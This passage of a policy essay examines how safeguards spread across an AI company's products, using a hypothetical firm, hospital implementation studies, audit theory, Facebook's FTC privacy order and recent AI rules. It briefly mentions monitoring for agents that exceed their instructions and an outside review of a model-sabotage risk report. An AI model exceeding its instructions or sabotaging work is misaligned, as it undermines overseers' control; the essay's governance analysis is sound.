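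A surgeon led each team, but in at least seven hospitals that was not enough. The difference between the more and less successful hospitals was whether the surgeon coached the others and told them that their observations were needed. In six of the seven most successful hospitals, team members remembered the surgeon saying so. Naming a transfer owner at Larkfield might have disappointing results for the same reason if the owner treats the filter only as software to install.

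Whether junior staff speak up matters for a safeguard because they are often the first to notice a fault. An engineer at Larkfield who finds that the image filter isn't blocking anything may keep quiet if the last person to report a failed safeguard was blamed for a delayed launch.

### Knowing what and knowing how

Tucker, Nembhard and Edmondson (2007), in *Implementing New Practices*, distinguished two kinds of learning that people tend to lump together as "knowledge". They surveyed project teams in 23 intensive care units for newborns that were trying to introduce new or better practices. The teams used what the researchers called "learn-what" activities to identify the best current practice, and "learn-how" activities to work out how to carry out a practice in their own unit.

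Units that did more learn-how were more successful at implementing practices, while learn-what made no reliable difference. Psychological safety was associated with more learn-how and seemed to help implementation that way, presumably because people who fear blame are reluctant to try something in front of colleagues and admit that it failed.

For Larkfield, learn-what would be reading the chat team's documents or attending a talk about the filter. Learn-how would be running the filter on a week of image requests, discussing the mistakes and trying again with another threshold. A company that responds to a missing safeguard by improving its internal library is promoting learn-what, which had no measurable effect in these units. The image team still has to learn that the filter exists. All 23 units already had a practice in mind, so the study can't show how much learn-what matters before a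 team reaches that stage.

Practices backed by stronger evidence were also more successful. In Szulanski's survey, by contrast, doubts about whether a practice worked mattered little, perhaps because companies had chosen practices they already believed in. Doctors expect trials, but AI product teams rarely have anything as convincing for a safeguard from another product, so lack of proof may hold back more transfers at AI companies than it did at the companies Szulanski surveyed.

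A leader's behaviour affects whether people speak up. *Making it safe* (Nembhard, 2006) also used surveys from 23 neonatal units and found support for a link between leaders' inclusion of lower-status colleagues, psychological safety and work on improving care. Inclusive behaviour requires few resources, but a company can't create it by changing an organisation chart.

Moving staff between teams may help in a less planned way. *Unsettling Settled Knowing* followed a merger of two neonatal units for two years. The staff had similar training but did the same work in different ways. They unexpectedly began comparing their methods when novices arrived and struggled to learn a consistent way of working from colleagues who disagreed. Similarly, long-serving staff at Larkfield have stopped asking why only one team checks for self-harm, but a new engineer who spends a month with each team might ask.

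### An accident that doesn't happen

Most of these studies concern practices whose results people can see. A textile owner can count defects within weeks, and a surgical team knows the same day whether an operation went well. A safeguard's effect is harder to see because the incidents it is meant to prevent usually don't happen without it either.

Larkfield's image tool had a 2 per cent chance of a scandal each year (an invented figure). Even without a filter, it would have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding a scandal for ten years (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), so ten quiet years after installing a filter would be little evidence that it worked. The team would need about 150 quiet years to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the filter had left the risk unchanged. The Indian consultants' best method, a trial that convinces the sceptics, would therefore take too long here.

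Of the 38 practices, preventive maintenance is the most like a safeguard, because its benefit is also a problem prevented. Few of the owners thought it worth doing before the trials, but looms break down often enough that the breakdowns can be counted. Scandals are too rare for that, so an AI team has to count something more frequent, such as harmful pictures that the filter stopped or that a tester managed to produce. A manager may reasonably ask how many of those pictures would have hurt anybody, and no one can answer precisely.

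The research probably also understates how much motive matters in adopting safeguards. A textile owner kept the profit from better maintenance, and the surgical and neonatal teams were treating their own patients. When a practice benefits the people who have to adopt it, ignorance and lack of time are the main remaining obstacles. Larkfield's image team would bear the burden of a filter and get only a small part of the benefit. So evidence that willing teams need help learning doesn't show that an unwilling team would adopt the filter if somebody explained it.

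All the hospitals and neonatal units had also decided to try something new, and the textile firms had accepted a consultant's help. Like Szulanski's survey, these studies leave out teams that never considered the practice. An ownership gap would cause the most harm among those teams, so its near absence from the results is not evidence that it is rare.

Speed is another difference. *Deliberate Learning to Improve Performance in Dynamic Service Settings* (Nembhard and Tucker, 2011) studied hospital intensive care units, where conditions also change quickly, and found that units which invested more in team learning performed worse at first but had 18 per cent lower mortality after three years. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about one year. A product team that expects to wait three years for the benefit may be working on a different model or product long before then.

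Some of what a team learns would still be useful after a change of model. The image team would still know which kinds of requests cause trouble and which colleagues to ask. Thresholds and test results would go out of date much sooner, so a transfer owner would have to return to the team each time the model changed.

AI teams can partly make up for this by testing changes quickly. A surgical team can learn only from the patients it has, whereas an AI team can run a new filter on thousands of recorded requests in an afternoon, change a setting and run it again. OpenAI went through such a cycle with the confirmation policy for its dots agents. The neonatal result about learn-how may therefore apply to AI better than the hospitals' timetable does. This is an inference, because nobody measured whether OpenAI's teams learned faster than others.

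### A test inside an AI company

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these remedies against each other in an AI or software company. The closest are the survey of product managers by Smith and colleagues, which covers incentives, and the TV 2 case, which covers practices that stayed in one team, but neither was an experiment.

A large AI company with ten products could run the experiment itself. For each of the 90 possible transfers from one product to another, it could draw lots three times to decide whether the receiving team gets an engineer on loan, whether a central budget pays the costs, and whether a named person is responsible for completing the transfer. Each remedy would then apply to about half the transfers, and the company could measure success by testing the safeguard in the receiving product six months later.

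If each of the three conditions holds half the time, as in the right-hand column of the table of remedies, about 56 per cent of transfers with a given remedy would succeed, compared with 28 per cent of those without it. An experiment of this size would detect that difference roughly four times in five. It would also show whether two remedies together work better than either alone, though less reliably, because fewer transfers would get each combination.

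In practice the transfers wouldn't be independent. An engineer on loan to the image team for one filter would probably teach the team things that help with the next, and a team that gets money for one transfer may refuse to do others without it. The company could avoid this by drawing lots for whole products, but then it would be comparing five products with five others and could detect only a very large effect.

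## Whether audits and mandates make safeguards spread

An AI company can look for missing safeguards without knowing why they are missing. An auditor can check each product against a set of criteria and record which safeguards it lacks. A chief executive, regulator or court can go further with a mandate that product teams add them. Most of the evidence on whether audits or mandates work comes from hospitals and privacy law. Nobody appears to have measured their effect on AI safeguards.

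### Searching the coverage table

Suppose Larkfield now has eight products and twelve safeguards that might apply to each, so its coverage table has 96 cells. Ten are wrongly empty, meaning the product needs the safeguard but lacks it, and nobody decided to leave it out.

The auditor starts by listing every product from server records, since every product has to send its requests to the model. Larkfield's organisation chart leaves out the prototype that two engineers put online in the spring and the old version that a few customers still use. The auditor then fills in the table from documents and the teams' own answers. Some teams will have formally adopted a safeguard without implementing it, so the auditor also runs the same test on every product. Finally, the auditor reports the gaps to someone who can order a fix, because a team that had refused a filter could refuse again if the report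 went only to the product teams.

The test needs some adapting for each product. A request for self-harm methods might be a typed message in the chat app, a description of a picture in the image tool, and a comment inside a file for the coding agent. Common Sense Media, an outside group, did something similar when it tested Grok through its app, its website, and its account on X.

The test also has to include enough requests, because the model's own refusals can hide a missing filter. Suppose the image tool has no filter but the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests. If the auditor tries 20 harmful requests, there is a 36 per cent chance that the model refuses them all (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and the tool looks fully protected. With 100 requests, the chance is below 1 per cent. An auditor inside the company can also check the server logs to see whether a filter ran.

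Testing 96 cells this way is a lot of work, and Larkfield might prefer to check a random sample. If the auditor picks ten cells, the first has an 86 in 96 chance of being in order, the second then has an 85 in 95 chance, and so on. The chance of missing every gap is

(86/96) × (85/95) × … × (77/87) ≈ 0.31

| Cells checked at random | Chance of missing all ten gaps | Gaps found on average |
|---|---|---|
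| 10 | 31% | 1 |
| 20 | 8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2% | 3 |
| 96 | 0% | 10 |

A sample of 30 will almost certainly show that Larkfield has a problem, but it will miss about seven of the ten gaps. Sampling is good for estimating how common errors are, but Larkfield needs to know which products have the gaps, so a sample is mainly useful for deciding whether to do the full check.

A narrow audit scope does more damage than a small sample, because extra testing can't reveal anything about products the audit leaves out. An audit of three products examines 36 cells and leaves out the other 60. Larkfield would probably choose its three best-known products, which are likely to have the most safeguards. If those three had only one gap in total, the auditor could truthfully report that 35 of 36 cells were in order, even though nine of the 60 unexamined cells, or 15 per cent, would be wrongly empty.

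An audit can also be narrow in the number of safeguards it checks. An audit of four safeguards against catastrophic misuse covers 32 combinations of safeguard and product if it includes all eight products, and 12 if it includes only three.

### Auditors inside the company

An outside tester has no server logs and may not know that a prototype exists. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most advanced models should have an internal team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board of directors instead of to senior management. Such teams are common in banks and other listed companies.

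Schuett explains the role of internal audit with the Three Lines Model, a widely used scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that provide the products. The second line, which includes Larkfield's central safety team, supports and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. The board needs it because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If Larkfield's chief executive assures the board that the company has a self-harm filter, an internal auditor can add that the image tool doesn't use it.

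"Internal audit" is also used more loosely to mean any audit by a company's own staff. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way and proposes a procedure for examining an AI system before launch. The company's auditors define the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system and then consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This should work well for deciding what one new product needs, but an auditor who follows a single product through development has less reason to notice that another team has already solved the same problem. An auditor who reports to the board and has access to every division is better placed to notice this.

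Schuett found no public sign that the leading AI developers had an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues later described a possible design in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They start from an "audit universe", an inventory of everything in the company that an auditor could examine, which is close to a coverage table. However, the units in their worked example are controls, such as "post-deployment monitoring" and "safety classifier design and effectiveness", that aren't tied to particular products. The example is only an illustration, but a company that copied it literally could test monitoring in its chat app, mark the unit as audited and never check monitoring in its coding agent. To avoid this, Larkfield would need a separate entry for each control in each product.

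The usual audit timetable could also hide gaps. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors typically review areas they rate as high-risk every year and low-risk ones only every two to three years. That is sensible when the ratings are right, but Larkfield's image tool might get a low rating only because nobody monitors it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that pace, a company could release ten models before the auditors reached the image tool. Briefly testing every product each year, whatever its rating, would reduce this problem.

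Outsiders may dismiss an in-house audit team as "marking one's own homework", but an outside firm also knows the systems less well and may not get access to sensitive ones. When the evaluation group METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Gomez and colleagues recommend an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. They also warn that auditors without access to technical or operational records can judge only how a control should work. Such auditors could read the chat team's design document and conclude that Larkfield has the filter, without discovering where it is missing.

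Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise a bad practice. A less obvious benefit is that an engineer who finds that the image filter isn't blocking anything could tell the auditors without going through a manager whose launch the news would delay.

### What a certificate covers

AI companies already pay outside firms to examine some of their controls, and many publish the certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certifier checks whether the management system meets the standard, which is different from testing every product with harmful requests.

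An organisation seeking ISO 42001 certification chooses which of its activities the management system covers. When Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, announced its certification in November 2024, it listed four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Rekognition, which analyses images and faces, was not on the list. Amazon may have protected Rekognition just as carefully, but the certificate was no evidence either way. A customer who knew only that Amazon Web Services was certified could easily assume that the certificate covered all its services.

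The standard also requires an organisation to state which of the listed controls it applies and to justify any that it excludes. This resembles the difference between "omitted" and "absent" in a coverage table. But the statement covers the whole management system, so it could list a control as applied even though one service lacks it.

Certificates still have some value because they show that an outsider checked something. Gomez and colleagues think certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but found little evidence that outside checks covered a developer's governance as a whole or whether it follows its own safety framework.

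### What feedback achieves in hospitals

Even a complete audit only produces a list of gaps, which a product team can ignore. Healthcare researchers have tested many times whether people change what they do after learning how well they perform. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised studies from before mid-2020 in which health professionals, mostly doctors, received measurements of their own performance.

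On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the desired practice by 6.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), for example from 60 per cent to about 66 per cent. This average gives larger studies more weight. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and in about a quarter of the comparisons performance stayed the same or got worse. An earlier edition of the review, summarised in *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*, found a median of 4.3 points in 140 trials, so the estimated effect has not grown as the number of studies doubled.

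The way people receive audit results seems to affect how much they improve. Feedback was associated with larger improvements when it concerned one person's work instead of a team's, compared that person with top performers, involved a local colleague the person already knew and included a plan for improvement. It also had more effect where performance was initially poor. Repeated feedback had a smaller effect than Cochrane's reviewers had expected. These findings come from comparing different trials, which may also have differed in other ways.

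For Larkfield, this suggests that a red cell in a spreadsheet is a poor way to tell the image team about its filter. An engineer from the chat team might instead visit, explain that the chat app blocks 98 of 100 test requests while the image tool blocks 60, and bring a plan for closing the gap. The analogy is loose, because a doctor has to follow a guideline again with every patient, whereas a team can install a filter once and mostly leave it running, so feedback might do more for safeguards than for prescribing. But doctors also have a professional duty to their patients, and a product team may care less about users it never meets.

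Feedback leaves the decision with the person who receives it. An order doesn't, and a large American hospital company has tried one.

### How HCA spread a routine against infections

Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2013) reported the REDUCE MRSA trial in *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection*. The Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) ran about 160 hospitals at the time, and the researchers randomly assigned 43 of them to one of three routines for their intensive care units. One group tested patients for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, and isolated the carriers, as all the hospitals had done before. A second group also treated the carriers with an antibiotic nose ointment, mupirocin, and daily washing with the disinfectant chlorhexidine. The third group skipped the test and gave every patient both treatments.

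| Routine | Bloodstream infections per 1,000 days, before | During the trial | Estimated change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and isolate carriers | 4.2 | 4.1 | −1% |
| Also treat carriers | 4.8 | 3.7 | −22% |
| Treat everyone | 6.1 | 3.6 | −44% |

The rate fell most in the group where everyone was treated. That group also started with the highest rate, so part of its improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. Even so, the groups' improvements differed by much more than chance would easily explain.

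The researchers checked compliance in each unit one day a week and held coaching calls at least monthly. Even so, the share of patients in the third group who received the ointment ranged from 41 per cent at one hospital to 99 per cent at another. A company that looked only at the group's average of 86 per cent wouldn't have known that one hospital was giving the ointment to fewer than half its patients.

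In January 2013 HCA introduced the third routine in its hospitals that had not been in the trial. *Closing the Translation Gap* (Septimus, Hickok and colleagues, 2016) followed 95 of these hospitals, all of which had adopted the routine by June. Bloodstream infections linked to central venous catheters fell by 23.5 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.87 per 1,000 catheter-days. The follow-up study had no comparison group, but infections showed no sign of declining in the two years before the change, unlike in England, where they were already falling when its catheter programme began.

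This is the best example in the healthcare research of a company testing a safety practice in some of its units and then extending it to the rest. HCA backed its order with a central team that ran the programme, supplied a toolkit, arranged five coaching calls and answered the hospitals' questions. Doctors spoke to colleagues who worried that the ointment would breed resistant bacteria, and shared electronic records let the team track each hospital's progress. Because the programme dealt with knowledge, ownership and motive together, Septimus and colleagues can't say how much the order contributed. They also checked compliance only informally, and they warn that hospitals without a strong system for improving quality might not get the same result.

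Hospitals elsewhere were slower to adopt the nose ointment. A decade later, according to HCA Healthcare (2023), most intensive care units washed patients with chlorhexidine, but only a third gave all of them the ointment, largely because of fears about antibiotic resistance. Washing was easier to adopt because nurses could do it without a doctor's order. The comparison suggests that one company can spread a practice among its own units much faster than an industry without a central authority can.

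Resistance to a mandate is a serious reason to hesitate, because an order can override a good objection as easily as a bad one. HCA had a large trial to support its order. But if Larkfield's chief executive told every team to install the eating-disorder filter, the coding agent team would have to comply even though nearly all the filter's alarms there would be false. Larkfield could avoid this by requiring each team, by a fixed date, either to install a safeguard or to record why omitting it is justified.

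### When an audit produces paperwork

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic reason to doubt that formal requirements change much. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them and because they bring legitimacy and resources. These structures often fit the daily work badly, so an organisation can decouple the two, keeping the structure without making the work follow it. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, because an inspector might discover the mismatch.

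Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often fail to inspect the work they are supposed to check. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems instead of the work those systems were meant to control. The systems were easier to check because they left records. Power described two ways this can go wrong. The organisation may set up an office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or the audit may affect the work too much, so that people aim for whatever the auditors can count.

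At Larkfield, a new compliance officer might fill all 96 cells of the table by emailing the teams a form, or the teams might install the cheapest filter that counts as "present", which would improve the table without making users any safer. Schuett has a similar worry about AI developers that promise to pause work if their safety measures are inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to record the measures as adequate whether or not they are.

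Some organizations have had good paperwork but bad controls. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. It had written risk registers and incident policies but had left known software weaknesses unrepaired. After Ontario told its hospitals to report on their use of a surgical checklist, they reported almost universal use, but deaths did not clearly fall.

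Meyer, Rowan and Power offered theories and examples but did not estimate how often audits fail, and the HCA programme is a fair counterexample. HCA judged its routine by infections, which are much harder to reduce through paperwork alone. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to send harmful requests to the product and count how many get through. A team could still train its filter on the auditor's examples, so the auditor would have to change them periodically.

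### Facebook's privacy order

Privacy regulators have already ordered one technology company to apply a safety process to all its products. In 2012 Facebook settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through another developer's app. PwC's conclusion is hard to reconcile with this discovery, and it is the kind of result Power's argument would predict.

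The FTC then accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. In a settlement announced in July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which requires it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release. The required privacy programme explicitly covers WhatsApp and Instagram. An independent committee of the board oversees the programme, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance. To address the weakness of the earlier assessments, the FTC also required the outside assessor to gather facts and run tests instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's management asserts.

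As written, this mandate is close to ideal for spreading a safeguard between a company's products. It covers every product, requires a decision on each one, gives the assessor access and sends the results to people who can order a fix.

The results are disputed. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not fully complied with the order. It said the independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta called the move a political stunt. The public knows the assessor's findings mostly through the FTC's account, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps affected particular apps or the whole programme.

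Meta promised that children using Messenger Kids could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC alleged that between late 2017 and 2019, children could in some circumstances reach unapproved people through group chats and group video calls. An auditor who tested only one-to-one messages would have found the safeguard working. The alleged gap predates the new order taking effect, so it isn't evidence that the order failed, but it suggests that even checking safeguards product by product can miss gaps within a product.

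A required review can also become lighter over time. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk reviews, according to internal documents. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. That may be a reasonable use of staff, but it requires a person or software to identify correctly which decisions are low-risk.

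The FTC's order requires Meta to apply privacy safeguards to all its products, but it does not cover other kinds of safeguards. It therefore did not stop Meta from having a rule in 2025 that permitted its chatbots on three apps to hold romantic conversations with children.

### What current AI rules would catch

Unlike Facebook's order, the newest AI rules mostly cover several kinds of danger and apply to models rather than products. They leave each company to work out what the rules mean for its products.

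On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies are to have: internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

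In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
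| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance | End of January 2027 |

As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives their purpose as "to monitor model safety", with no mention of products.

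The accord has a good reporting line, because a board committee can order a product team to act, but its scope is weaker. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the controls are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies must also ensure that models don't break into systems. None of this covers a self-harm filter. The outside auditor also assesses only "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so if Larkfield never intended its image tool to have a control, the auditor would have no failure to report there.

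The accord might still catch some gaps between products. Companies deploy models in products, so a careful auditor could ask whether monitoring for agents that exceed their instructions covers every product where the model runs. At OpenAI, the auditor would find that Chat Completions doesn't use the company's misalignment monitoring, and that OpenAI has published a reason. At another company, the auditor might find an interface that everyone had forgotten.

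The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under the code's eighth commitment, a company must assign responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate and have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose who does the checking.

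The chapter covers models, not the systems that companies build with them. But companies are supposed to consider the software in which a model may foreseeably be used, because that software can change how well a safeguard works. An assessor therefore has a reason to ask whether a protection against cyberattacks works as well in the coding agent as in the chat app. The chapter doesn't require anyone to list every product, and a missing eating-disorder filter would probably not count as a large-scale danger.

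California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law does not require an outside audit, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

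Nearly all the gaps in Larkfield's table would therefore fall outside SB 53. The law could be enforced if Larkfield promised in its framework to run a filter against biological weapons in every product and one product lacked it, but someone, most likely an employee, would first have to discover the gap. A company could avoid that risk by making a vaguer promise.

| Rule | What it covers | Image tool has no self-harm filter | Coding agent has no monitoring for unauthorised actions |
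|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Models, mainly for security threats | Probably missed | Caught if the auditor checks each product |
| EU code, safety chapter | Models, for large-scale risks | Probably missed | Caught if the company's risk assessment includes the agent |
| California's SB 53 | Models, for catastrophic risks | Missed | Caught only if the company had promised the monitoring and someone reports the gap |
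| Facebook's privacy order | Every new or modified product, for privacy | Missed | Missed, unless the actions affect privacy |

These are interpretations of the rules' wording, because no auditor or regulator has yet published a case of either kind under the three AI rules. The companies that signed the accord could make it much more useful for finding such gaps without changing its text. Their minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could require a list of every product that runs each model and a test of each control in each product.
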